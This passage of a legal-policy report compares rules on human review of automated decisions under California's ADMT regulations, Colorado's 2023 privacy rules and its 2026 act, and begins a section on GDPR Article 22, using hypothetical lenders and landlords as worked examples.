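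However, reviewing only appeals would take the lender's underwriters much less time. If one in ten refused applicants appealed, the underwriters would need 20 hours a month, compared with 200 hours to read all 800 refusals. The other 720 applicants would get no review, including any whom the program had wrongly refused but who lacked the knowledge or time to object.

Some employers and schools do not have to offer even an appeal. One exception covers admission and hiring, where the business uses the technology solely to assess someone's ability to do the work or the course. Another covers allocating work and setting pay. In both cases, the technology must work for the business's purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate. The November 2024 proposal would also have required the business to evaluate the technology and adopt policies, procedures and training, but the agency dropped those steps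 to simplify compliance. Under these rules, a company could therefore reject job applicants using software alone, name the exception in its notice, and offer them no appeal to a human.

### Dates and who sees what

According to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, the rules took effect on January 1, 2026, and businesses must provide notices, opt-outs and responses to access requests from January 1, 2027. The risk assessment requirement started earlier. A business must complete an assessment before it begins a new covered activity, but has until December 31, 2027 for activities already under way when the rules took effect. It must update the assessment within 45 days after a material change.

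The first submissions to the agency are due by April 1, 2028, covering assessments from 2026 and 2027. They contain the number of assessments for each type of activity, the categories of personal information involved, a contact and an attestation under penalty of perjury. The agency dropped a proposed requirement that businesses also submit abridged assessments. Its officials will see that a landlord carried out one assessment of ADMT, but not what the technology does or whether anybody checks it. To find out, the agency or the attorney general must request the full report, which the business has 30 days to provide. The public gets only the agency's summary of the filings and any notices or responses to access requests that people choose to share.

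A business with qualified reviewers may still have to do a risk assessment for other reasons, including selling personal information, processing sensitive information, or using automated processing to infer a worker's performance or reliability from systematic observation. An employer that monitors its staff this way must assess the monitoring even if a manager makes every promotion decision. But the assessment has to explain how an output is used to make a significant decision only when the technology is ADMT, so the employer would not have to explain how the manager uses the results.

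### From "substantially facilitate" to "substantially replace"

The agency's November 2024 proposal was much broader, covering technology that executed a decision, replaced human decisionmaking or "substantially facilitated" it. Under the CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), for example, a business was using ADMT if it used a spreadsheet to find out what its best managers had in common, then looked for those traits in junior employees to decide whom to promote.

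Businesses argued that the agency had no power to regulate so broadly. One objector said in a comment published by the CPPA that "automated decisionmaking" was a term of art from European privacy law, and that the agency was using its authority over automated decisions to regulate human ones. CalChamber wanted the opt-out limited to significant decisions made without human involvement. Governor Gavin Newsom also urged the agency to be cautious, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*.

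In May 2025 the CPPA changed "facilitate" to "replace", which gave CalChamber most of what it had asked for on this point, but the agency did not accept the legal argument. When a commenter said that even "substantially replace" exceeded the statute, the agency answered that its mandate was not limited to "solely" automated decisions, so by its own account it could have kept assisted decisions within the rules. It said it chose the narrower definition to concentrate on riskier uses, to simplify the rules for businesses "at this time", and to match other jurisdictions more closely.

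The CPPA also considered cost. It estimated that the May changes cut direct costs to businesses over ten years from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. Both figures cover the whole package, including cybersecurity audits, which make up 71 percent of the lower figure. Part of the reduction came from correcting the baseline for those audits and part from fewer hours spent on audits and risk assessments, so it cannot all be attributed to narrowing the definition of ADMT.

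The remaining ADMT rules account for $448 million, or 9 percent of the total. The agency expected 5,233 firms, a tenth of the businesses in its estimate, to have to follow them, at about $86,000 per firm over ten years. It based the number of firms on its "knowledge and expertise", and the real number will depend on how many businesses conclude that their reviewers qualify. The agency estimated benefits of $282 billion over the same period, all from avoided losses to cybercrime. It did not include the value of catching wrongful refusals, so its figures cannot show whether covering assisted decisions would have been worth the expense.

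Advocates objected that the new definition assumed that human reviewers perform better than they do. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) argued that people tend to over-rely on automated systems, so rules that exclude tools for assisting human decisions ignore a known risk. Consumer Watchdog said the opt-out now appeared to apply only where technology fully replaced a person's judgment. Other commenters warned that companies would use token reviewers, much as employers in New York City had avoided a notice law by claiming human discretion. They asked the agency to require reviewers to have "sufficient authority, resources, and time".

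The CPPA replied that its definition already set a clear standard and that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage". This is legally correct, because merely calling someone a reviewer does not satisfy the conditions. The agency's reply about time and resources also helps investigators, because in it the agency explains what it thinks analysis involves. However, that reply appears in a 141-page appendix, and the three conditions themselves do not mention time.

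Enforcement is the harder problem. A business that wrongly believes its reviewers qualify will not send notices, and may have no other reason to carry out a risk assessment. The agency would then have no filing to question or report to request, and would probably have to rely on a complaint or a whistleblower. But an applicant who received no notice has little reason to suspect that the business should have sent one. The 2023 questions would have been more useful here, because a business would have had to describe even an inadequate reviewer.

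Employers have less to gain than landlords or lenders from claiming that human review takes a decision outside the privacy agency's rules. Francis and Gluck note that the California Civil Rights Council's separate rules on employment discrimination apply to automated systems that influence or support a decision, even when a human makes the final decision. An employer with a qualified reviewer may not have to provide the privacy agency's notices and opt-outs, but may still be liable for a biased hiring tool.

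The board voted 5–0 to adopt the rules on July 24, 2025. EPIC called the result weak and blamed "intense lobbying" by large technology companies and others. Alastair Mactaggart, who had opposed the broader draft in 2024, urged the board to move forward and remove uncertainty, and told colleagues that "nothing is written in stone", according to the IAPP. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved the rules in September 2025, and the CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations* lists the rulemaking as complete. In its statement of reasons, the agency left open the possibility of revisiting the definition of ADMT in a future rulemaking.

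## Colorado's 2023 privacy rules: three degrees of human involvement

Colorado also rewards businesses whose staff properly review automated decisions, but less than California does. Such a business may refuse to let people opt out of the automated process, though it must still tell them what its reviewers do and assess the risks in writing.

The state passed the Colorado Privacy Act in 2021. The act and the rules that implement it took effect on July 1, 2023, two years before California adopted its own rules. They cover profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their finances, reliability or behaviour. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* define three classes of processing in Rule 2.02:

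- Solely Automated processing has "no human review, oversight, involvement, or intervention".
- Human Reviewed processing has a reviewer, but that person's engagement "does not rise to the level required" for Human Involved processing.
- Human Involved processing has a person who gives "meaningful consideration" to the available data or to any output, and who has "the authority to change or influence the outcome".

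### One landlord in three classes

Suppose a rental company collects data on more than 100,000 Coloradans a year through its listings website, which is enough for the act to apply. The company's own program scores each applicant from 0 to 100, using the application form and payment records from its other buildings, and recommends refusing anyone who scores below 50. The company could handle those recommendations in three ways.

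| What happens to applicants who score below 50 | Class | Must the company honour an opt-out? |
|---|---|---|
| The program sends the refusal, and nobody looks at the case | Solely Automated | Yes |
| A leasing agent sees a list of names and scores and clicks "confirm" | Human Reviewed | Yes |
| A manager reads the application and payment records, compares them with the score, and can approve the applicant | Human Involved | No, but it must explain why it is declining |

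Human Involved processing requires a person who both considers the case and has the authority to change the outcome. The leasing agent would not qualify if they could reverse refusals but clicked "confirm" without thinking about the cases. The manager would not qualify either if head office had forbidden any departure from the score.

The standard is looser than California's in three respects. First, a Colorado reviewer can consider the data *or* the output, whereas a California reviewer must analyse the output together with other relevant information. Inside Privacy's *Colorado AG Files Final Rules Implementing CPA* reads the Colorado rule the same way. A leasing agent who saw only scores, but had authority to reverse refusals, could therefore claim to have considered each score carefully. That claim might fail, because it is hard to see how someone could meaningfully consider the number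 46 alone, but the definition does not rule it out. Second, authority to "influence" the outcome is enough, so a manager who can only send head office a recommendation might qualify. Third, the definition does not require reviewers to know how to interpret a score.

The example uses the company's own program because the act exempts certain data that businesses handle under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which will often include a tenant-screening report bought from a supplier. According to the Colorado Attorney General's guidance page, *Colorado Privacy Act (CPA)*, the act also exempts financial institutions subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and does not protect people acting as employees or job applicants. The profiling opt-out covers decisions on lending, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment, health care and essential goods and services, but because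 of these exclusions, many lenders and employers have no duties under it.

### Declining an opt-out

Under Rule 9.04, the company must offer a clear way to opt out at or before the time it scores someone. If someone opts out of Solely Automated or Human Reviewed processing, the company must stop using that person's data for the profiling as soon as feasible. The profiling rules do not specify how the company must then decide on the application, though the obvious alternative is for a person to read it.

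The three classes therefore lead to only two outcomes. The separate Human Reviewed class is still useful because it prevents a company from arguing, as it could under a "solely automated" test, that the opt-out does not apply because an agent clicks on every refusal.

If the processing is Human Involved, the company may decline the request. It must then tell the applicant:

- which decision the profiling affects, and which categories of personal data it uses;
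- the logic of the profiling, in plain language;
- "the role of meaningful human involvement" in the profiling and the decision, also in plain language;
- how it uses the profiling in the decision;
- the benefits and potential consequences of the decision;
- how to correct or delete the data.

The company can withhold trade secrets, and it can send a link if its privacy notice already contains the information. An applicant may therefore receive a general description of how managers review applications without learning whether a manager has read theirs. The description would be useful if the company wrote that a regional manager reads the form and payment records before every refusal and can approve an applicant at any score. If the company wrote only that trained professionals take part in all decisions, the applicant could not tell whether it was entitled to decline the request.

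Timing is another weakness. A business has 45 days to answer a request and can take another 45 if reasonably necessary, and by then someone applying for an apartment may have lost it.

A mixed process is harder to classify. The manager might read only the applications that score between 40 and 49, while the program refuses everyone below 40. As with the California lender's notices, the company has to offer the opt-out before it knows whose files a person will read. The rules do not address this case. The safest course would be to honour every opt-out, since the program might refuse any applicant by itself.

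### Why the state separated the classes

The department gave its reasons in the *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* that accompanied its October 2022 draft. It said research had shown that profiling poses significant risks without meaningful human intervention, especially when it affects access to education, financial services and housing. Without human review, software might discriminate against people or wrongly deny them services. The department distinguished levels of involvement because "increased human involvement may offer corresponding levels of Consumer protection".

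The department cited seven academic works on the risks of automation, including *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. It did not directly cite any of them for the idea that more human involvement gives more protection, and its own wording was cautious. It also did not explain why it separated Solely Automated from Human Reviewed processing when both lead to the same result.

The reasoning supports requiring better reviewers more clearly than it supports removing the opt-out. An applicant who cannot opt out loses the right to avoid the score and gets a manager's attention in return. This is a reasonable exchange if managers catch the program's mistakes. But a manager who sees a score of 38 before opening the file may read the application less generously than one who never saw a score. Some applicants would prefer a manager who hasn't seen a score, and Rule 9.04 lets the company refuse them that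 choice.

### What the privacy notice must contain

Rule 9.03 requires the company to explain in its privacy notice how it uses profiling in the decision, "including the role of human involvement, if any", so applicants can learn about the human role without requesting an opt-out. The company must also identify the decision, the categories of data and the logic, and set out the benefits and potential consequences. It must explain how to opt out and disclose whether it has evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias, along with the result. As when it declines an opt-out request, the company need not reveal trade secrets.

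A Colorado company with a human reviewer has to describe the reviewer's role, whether the reviewer studies the file or just clicks "confirm". In California's pre-use notice, that description is largely optional. The words "if any" in Colorado's rule leave some doubt about what a company with no reviewer must disclose. The company could read them as permission to say nothing, and an applicant might then assume that somebody reads the applications. Stating directly that no person reviews refusals would avoid that misunderstanding.

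If an applicant opts out and the company later asks for consent to resume profiling, Rule 9.05 requires the company to describe any human involvement again in its request. It must also explain the logic of the profiling and why the profiling is relevant to the decision. The applicant can then weigh the same facts before agreeing to be scored.

### An assessment in every class

Rule 9.06 requires a documented assessment before any profiling that poses a reasonably foreseeable risk of unfair or deceptive treatment, unlawful disparate impact (a discriminatory effect on a protected group), financial or physical injury, an offensive intrusion on privacy, or other substantial injury. The requirement expressly covers all three classes of profiling, including those with human involvement. A small harm to many people can count as substantial injury, and tenant screening would probably meet the test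 anyway because of the risk of discrimination.

The rule lists twelve items. Five concern the data, the decision, the system's logic and training data, its outputs, and why the profiling relates to the company's business. The other seven bear on people, oversight or safeguards:

- the benefits of automated processing over manual processing;
- for software bought from a supplier, its name and copies of evaluations of its accuracy and reliability, where relevant to the risks;
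- how the company uses the outputs, including whether they make the decision or substantially contribute to it;
- "the degree and details of any human involvement", if there is any;
- how the company evaluates the system for fairness and disparate impact, and the results;
- the safeguards that reduce the risks it has identified;
- the safeguards for data sets that the profiling produces.

California's September 2023 draft broke the phrase "degree and details" into six questions, but Colorado did not. The rental company could write that a manager reviews adverse recommendations and argue that this was enough. The attorney general could cite the word "details" to object, but Colorado does not specifically require the company to disclose the manager's qualifications, the limits of the manager's authority, the number of refusals reversed, or whether those reversals ever lead it to adjust the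 score.

A company with no reviewer can skip the item on human involvement, but it still has to explain why automated processing is better than manual processing. This requirement is similar to California's abandoned question about why no human took part, but it also applies to companies with reviewers. For example, a company whose managers read every low-scoring application would have to explain what the score adds to their work.

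Rule 8.04 requires the assessment to identify the people who contributed to it and to give the names, positions and signatures of those responsible for reviewing and approving it. These reviewers and approvers may be lawyers or executives who have never handled a rental application, so the assessment could still fail to show who is responsible for a wrongful refusal.

The rules require the company's assessment to be "a genuine, thoughtful analysis" showing that the benefits outweigh the risks once safeguards are in place. For profiling behind significant decisions, the company must update the assessment at least once a year and evaluate fairness and disparate impact again. It might have to update the assessment sooner if it replaced its managers with an agent who only clicked "confirm". The rules' examples of changes that affect risk include software, data and algorithms but not staff, though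 the list is not exhaustive.

A business can reuse an assessment written for another jurisdiction if it is reasonably similar in scope and effect to the one Colorado requires, or add a supplement if it is not. A business that reused its California report would probably need a supplement describing its reviewers.

Applicants have no right under these rules to see the assessment, and businesses do not file it routinely, but the attorney general can require a business to produce it within 30 days. This gives investigators more evidence than they have in California. Even a business that wrongly believes its reviewers qualify should have a privacy notice, an explanation for anyone whose opt-out it declined, and an assessment. Investigators could compare all three with what the managers do.

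### Enforcement and later changes

There is little sign that they have done so. Only the attorney general and district attorneys can enforce the act, and until January 2025 they had to give a business 60 days to fix a violation if a fix was possible. Enforcement began in July 2023 with educational letters to businesses. According to *Attorney General Phil Weiser launches enforcement of Colorado Privacy Act* (2023), the letters emphasised sensitive data and the right to opt out of targeted advertising and profiling.

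No public case appears to have tested how much thought "meaningful consideration" requires. The only enforcement mentioned on the attorney general's guidance page is the 2023 letters. *Summary of 2025 State AG Privacy Enforcement Actions* (Engrav and Haberman, 2025) lists no case brought by Colorado alone up to early November that year. Colorado did join California and Connecticut in an investigative sweep in September 2025, but according to Jenner & Block's *State Consumer Privacy Enforcement Update* (2025), it targeted businesses that ignored browser opt-out signals.

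An unsure business could ask the state. *New Colorado Privacy Act Rules Adopted* (Byte Back, 2024) reports that amendments adopted in December 2024 created a process for issuing opinion letters and interpretive guidance. The other changes concerned biometric data and children's privacy, and the amendments the department proposed in 2025 also dealt with children's data.

The three classes still stand. The Colorado General Assembly did not amend the privacy act when it passed its 2026 act on automated decisions, and it specified that complying with the new act does not excuse a breach of other law. The department's draft rules for the new act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), are separate from the privacy rules. The new act provides for human review after an adverse outcome but contains no opt-out, as DLA Piper (2026) points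 out. From January 1, 2027, a landlord subject to both laws will therefore have to handle opt-out requests before it scores applicants and requests for human review after it refuses them.

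## Colorado's 2026 act: human review after an adverse decision

Senate Bill 26-189 gives people the right to ask for a human to reconsider an adverse decision that software influenced. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, and it covers decisions from January 1, 2027. The 2023 privacy rules require businesses to describe their reviewers in advance, while the new act requires them to supply a reviewer when a refused applicant asks for one.

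The act replaced a 2024 law on discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems before the state had implemented it. The new act omits the earlier law's mandatory risk-management programs, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk's summary, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. An impact assessment can protect people who never complain, because the business writes it before the system refuses anyone. A human review helps only the person who requests it, but it examines an actual decision, so a business would find it harder to rely on general statements about oversight.

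The new act also covers many organisations that the privacy rules do not. It protects employees and job applicants and applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Health-care organisations and insurers are largely outside it, except as employers.

The act left much of the detail to the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser. His department published draft rules in August 2026 and revised them in October. He adopted a further version on November 19, according to the recruiting newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). In early December, the newsletter described the rules as adopted but not yet final.

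### When a score "materially influences" a decision

A person has a right to a review only if the software's output materially influenced the decision. Under the act, the output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental and clerical uses do not count.

A program that refuses every applicant who scores below a cut-off clearly meets both conditions. The case is harder when an underwriter sees a low score, reads the whole file and refuses the loan, because even the underwriter may not know whether the score affected the decision.

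The department dealt with this through a presumption that the business can rebut. The August draft offered two versions for comment, and Byte Back (2026) judged the second easier for businesses to satisfy. The department chose the second in October, according to Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The October draft presumed that an output had influenced the decision if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was "consistent with the outcome".

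The Chamber objected that the presumption confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool would trigger it. That is true, but the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the business, unlike the applicant, knows what its reviewer read and for how long.

The adopted rules seem to have removed the phrase without giving the Chamber what it wanted. As Staney quotes them, they presume influence if the software produces a score, ranking or recommendation about a person and the business reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". The presumption therefore arises once the decision-maker sees the score, whether or not the decision agrees with it. A decision that departs from the output is now one kind of evidence that a business can use in rebuttal. It can also show that the decision-maker:

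- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority and the subject-matter expertise to conduct the review.

In one example in the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot rebut the presumption.

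Proper human review can therefore take a decision outside the act, much as in California, and the applicant then loses the right to a notice and a second review. But a Colorado business needs evidence that the review took place. Colorado also lists reviewers' time as a factor, whereas California's agency mentioned it only in its replies to comments.

The hypothetical lender would have trouble with every refusal, including those where an underwriter read the file, because underwriters see a file only if the applicant scored below the cut-off. Even if the lender showed that its underwriters thought independently, it could still struggle to show that the score had not affected the outcome.

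### What the act requires of a reviewer

Section 6-1-1701(15) defines "meaningful human review". The business must designate a person with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. That person must also:

- consider "relevant, available primary evidence";
- have training to conduct the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors behind it.

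The act does not define primary evidence, but the term most naturally means the underlying material, such as rent receipts, pay slips or a court record, not a score that software calculates from it. A reviewer who considers only the software's output might qualify under Colorado's privacy rules but could not under the 2026 act.

The last condition depends on the system's developer. The lender's underwriters do not know which factors lowered an applicant's score and cannot work them out from the score itself. The act therefore requires developers to give deployers instructions for appropriate use, monitoring and, where applicable, meaningful human review. Developers must also disclose known limitations, including when the system should not be used. They do not have to reveal source code or model weights.

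The Colorado Department of Law's August draft says the instructions should tell the deployer what types of data the system needs, how to monitor and adjust it, and, as appropriate, how to determine the main factors behind a particular output. The draft uses "should" for this list and "must" for most other duties, so a developer might treat the list as advice. A developer that withholds a trade secret must cite its legal authority for doing so and still provide enough information to satisfy the act.

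These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured or licensed the tool for consequential decisions. A landlord who uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank tenants might receive no instructions. Under the August draft, a deployer breaks the law if it cannot explain how the software influenced the decision, so the lack of instructions would not excuse the landlord.

The act also makes it harder for developers and deployers to shift blame to each other. In a discrimination case under state law, the court must divide fault between them according to their relative responsibility, and a contract generally cannot make one pay for the other's discrimination. If the act had applied in Arroyo's case, WinnResidential and CoreLogic could still have disagreed about who caused the refusal, but a contract could not have settled the matter in advance.

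### What the refusal notice says about people

Under Rule 6.4 of the August draft, the notice due within 30 days of an adverse outcome must describe "the role of any human reviewer(s)" as well as the software's role. The rule includes sample wordings.

| Decision | Sample wording in the August draft |
|---|---|
| Software alone sets a tenant's security deposit | "An automated system was the sole basis used in making a decision" |
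| An employee reviews the refusal of a home-buying grant | "the decision was reviewed by an Organization A employee" |
| Two people review a refused promotion | "that decision was reviewed by two human reviewers" |
| Somebody checks a partial scholarship | "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision" |

The "sole basis" wording is the most useful of the four because the tenant learns from it that nobody has looked at the case, so a review might turn up something new. From the other wordings, the tenant learns that a review happened but not what the reviewer read or could change. A notice could use the same sentence whether a leasing agent clicked "confirm" on a list of names or a manager spent an hour on the file. The draft prohibits misleading notices, and an investigator could object if a business described a click as a review.

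In a better example from the same rule, an employer explains that an automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. The candidate then knows how much the interviewers contributed, but not what they thought.

The notice must also give the principal reasons for the outcome and identify any factor that led to an automatic denial. In the grant example, the applicant's income exceeded a limit of $75,000, which the notice describes as an automatic denial factor. Together with the sentence about the employee, this suggests that the employee could have corrected a wrong income figure but probably could not have waived the limit. The notice does not state this, so an applicant would have to infer it.

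### Choosing the reviewer

When an applicant requests a review, Rule 7.7 of the August draft requires, whenever feasible, a reviewer who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. At the lender, one underwriter could review a refusal by the other. If their manager had blocked a loan above $10,000, someone other than the underwriters would have to review that decision, because both report to the manager. A landlord with a single employee could argue that an independent reviewer was not feasible.

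The more serious the outcome, the more reviewers must know about the subject. Their training must cover accuracy and objectivity, the information the system considers, and the subject itself, so that they can recognise when more evidence would help. Reviewing a refused mortgage would presumably require more knowledge of lending than reviewing a refused store card application.

Upper management must not steer the reviewer towards a result, and the business must protect the reviewer from retaliation. The Polish managers who forbade job-centre staff to override the system would have broken this rule. Subtler pressure, such as a daily target for files reviewed, would be harder to detect.

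The draft bars ADMT from assisting in the review, so a business could not use a second algorithm to confirm the first one's score. Reviewers could probably still use a program to organise a long file, because the act's definition of ADMT excludes some tools that only summarise or present information for human review.

The business must confirm a request within 10 days and complete the review within 45. Where possible, it must suspend the adverse outcome until the review is complete. This could let a tenant stay in their home while the landlord reconsiders a refusal to renew the lease, but it may not help someone applying for a vacant apartment.

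The applicant must receive the decision, the type of review, the factors the reviewer considered, and the reasons. Those reasons must address the evidence in the case and cannot simply repeat the system's general logic.

The business must also keep a record that includes:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and relevant training;
- timestamps of the review;
- the primary evidence available to the reviewer;
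- the reviewer's access to information about the system;
- whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output, with a written justification.

For a single case, this record would provide much of the information about responsibility, qualifications and authority that California's 2023 draft would have required. A regulator could compare the timestamps with the justification and question, for example, a three-minute review of 60 pages. But the business would record which evidence was available, and a reviewer might have opened only some of it. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed in October, graduate student Kerry Thornhill proposed recording what reviewers actually considered.

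The draft also treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful. This is reasonable in an individual case, because a reviewer who reverses a decision has not deferred to the software. Reversals would be a poor measure of a whole department, though, because a business could reverse a few unimportant cases to make its reviewers look independent. A review can also be meaningful when the reviewer reads everything and upholds a correct refusal.

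### Auditing the system or weighing new evidence

Under the August draft, the reviewer first has to work out what kind of review could change the outcome. If the software may have malfunctioned, the review can consist of correcting it and running the decision again. If the software lacked important information or considered the wrong factors, the reviewer would probably need to weigh the applicant's evidence directly.

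The draft illustrates this with a property management company that uses software to decide which low-income tenants can renew their leases. The software analyzes two years of rent payments and rental violations and predicts that one tenant will not pay. The company relies on the prediction and refuses to renew the lease.

The tenant requests the data and learns that investigations had cleared the tenant of fault for some of the violations. The software had no record of those findings. The tenant asks for a review and sends proof.

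The reviewer has to read the tenant's proof and decide whether it changes the outcome. Auditing the software would not help, because even if it worked perfectly it would have no information about the investigations. The company then has to consider whether having a person review the proof is commercially reasonable. The draft presumes it is reasonable, because the tenant is losing housing, which it treats as a basic human need.

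In a second version, the data are correct and show no violations and two years of full, punctual payments. The reviewer knows how the software is supposed to work and suspects a malfunction, so the review becomes an audit. If the audit finds a fault, the company can correct the software and run the decision again. If the company cannot correct it, the reviewer must consider the evidence from the beginning.

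The audit seems a slow way to help this tenant, since a person could read two years of rent receipts in a few minutes and renew the lease. Other tenants may benefit more from an audit, because a fault that affected one good payer has probably affected others. Under the first version, the tenant may get a new lease while the software still runs without the results of investigations into other tenants' violations. The draft does not require the company to add those results to the system, so it omits the step that California's 2023 draft called calibration.

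The review in the store-card example is much more limited. A shopper applies for a card at the checkout, the software rejects the application, and the shopper requests a review. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal. Under the draft, no substantive review of the underlying evidence is necessary.

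This fits awkwardly with the act, which requires every reviewer to consider relevant, available primary evidence. A reviewer who checks only that a score of 590 is below 620 confirms the arithmetic without examining any evidence behind the score. Arguably, the score was the only relevant evidence, since the shopper in the example appears to have sent nothing else. If the shopper had shown that the score reflected somebody else's debt, the case would be more like the first lease example, though with lower stakes.

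Under the draft, how thorough a review is can therefore depend on what the applicant knows to send. The reviewer read the evidence properly in the tenant's case because the tenant had first requested the data and spotted the gap. An applicant who wrote only "please look again" might get only a check of the software.

### When a business can decline

The act requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A business could use such a phrase to avoid most reviews, so the August draft lists seven factors to weigh together:

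- the type of review required;
- the size of the harm;
- whether the business can reverse the outcome;
- how much a look at the primary evidence would add;
- the size and capacity of the business;
- the marginal cost and technical feasibility;
- the availability of qualified reviewers.

The business bears the burden of proof and must meet it with specific evidence. If the harm is a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", the draft presumes that a review is reasonable. The business can rebut this presumption only by showing that the review is technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome.

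A refused personal loan would probably not trigger that presumption, so the lender would have to argue from the factors. Suppose 80 of its 800 refused applicants request a review each month, and each review takes 45 minutes, including the written reasons. At $50 an hour, the 60 hours would cost $3,000, or $37.50 per review. A lender that approves more than 1,200 loans a month would struggle to argue that this cost is unreasonable. It would have a better case against auditing the credit score, because only the supplier can inspect the formula. But the type of review is one of the factors, and being unable to audit the score would not prevent the lender from having an underwriter read the applicant's file.

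The better reading is that a company with a rigid cut-off cannot avoid review by arguing that its policy allows no exceptions and that review therefore "could not change" the outcome. The act requires a reviewer with authority to override the decision, and a company that allows no exceptions has not designated one. Accepting the company's argument would also give the least flexible businesses the fewest obligations.

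### Objections and answers

Businesses argued that the act was vague and that the rules were too detailed. Before the August draft, CCIA (2026), a trade association of communications and technology firms, warned that the act's broad language could disrupt routine commercial and employment decisions. The department responded with presumptions, factors and examples. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, then described the draft as going well beyond the statute.

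Crenshaw made the same complaint about the October draft's human review rule, arguing that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. But the statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, to avoid defaulting to the output, and to have enough information to understand it. The objection is stronger against the August draft's rules on independence and retaliation, which have no direct counterpart in the act. The department can reply that the legislature told it to "clarify and implement" the right to review, and that reviewers who fear punishment for overriding the system have little real authority.

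The Chamber also opposed giving applicants their scores, saying this could help people reverse-engineer a model. It wanted businesses to disclose only the categories of data behind a score. The tenant in the lease example could not have learned from a category such as "rental history" that the results of the investigations were missing. That tenant needed the records more than the score, so the department could have accepted part of the objection without making the review useless. The October draft still required businesses to disclose both the score and the records.

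The most widespread complaint was about timing. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that at the October 26 hearing, business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained of the short compliance period and possible conflicts with existing laws. The Chamber asked for either staged deadlines or at least 12 months to comply after the final rules are published. In a letter accompanying the October draft, the department had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted. The Chamber replied that such a statement would not bind the attorney general later.

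The consumer groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay (a children's advocacy group) instead urged the department to strengthen the rules, and a lawyer from EPIC testified at the hearing.

The adopted rules keep several parts of the August draft on human review. Staney reports that businesses still have 10 days to confirm a request and 45 to finish the review, and that AI "may not assist". Businesses now have 15 days to answer a request for more information about the system. The August draft required them to provide this information immediately by link or telephone, or within 10 business days by mail or email.

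### Enforcement

Only the attorney general can enforce the act's notice and review duties. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That leaves very little capacity to check whether reviewers across the state read the evidence, so the department will probably depend on complaints.

If a business can fix a violation, it normally gets a 60-day cure period before the attorney general can sue. The attorney general can skip the cure period for knowing or repeated violations, and the requirement to offer one expires in 2030. It is unclear how a business would fix a careless review of an apartment application after somebody else has moved in. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions the state has filed and how many cure periods it has offered. An applicant who gets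 a perfunctory review cannot sue under the act but can still bring a claim under other laws, such as anti-discrimination laws.

Enforcement is also on hold because of a lawsuit that xAI, an AI company, filed in April 2026. The suit challenged the 2024 law, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Staney reports that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The act's effective date is still January 1, 2027.

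## The EU's GDPR: showing that a human really decided

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the source of the "solely automated" test, has applied since May 2018. Unlike the California and Colorado rules, it does not define a qualifying reviewer. Regulators and judges have had to work out what a reviewer must do, and in the leading case the judges expected the company to prove that its reviewers had done it.

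The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller is usually the deployer, but a company that supplies scores can be a controller too. The regulation covers controllers of any size, and individuals can sue a controller directly, which they cannot do under Colorado's 2026 act.

### A prohibition with three exceptions

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, describes the purpose as protecting people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains that solely automated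 decisions with such effects are lawful only if the person expressly consents, if they are necessary for a contract, or if EU or national law authorises them. A controller relying on consent or a contract must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

EU regulators interpreted Article 22 as a general prohibition, although its wording left room to argue that it applied only when somebody objected. They set out this interpretation in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018), which lawyers usually call WP251, and the EU Court of Justice later agreed. A controller therefore needs one of the three grounds before it sends its first automated refusal.

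If the hypothetical lender operated in the EU, the 500 monthly refusals that nobody reads would clearly fall under Article 22. The 1,200 automatic approvals probably would too, because a loan agreement has legal effects. The lender would most likely argue that automation is necessary for the contract. Under WP251, processing is not necessary if effective and less intrusive means exist. Human review may be one, since the lender already employs two people who read such files.

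### Less to explain when a person decides

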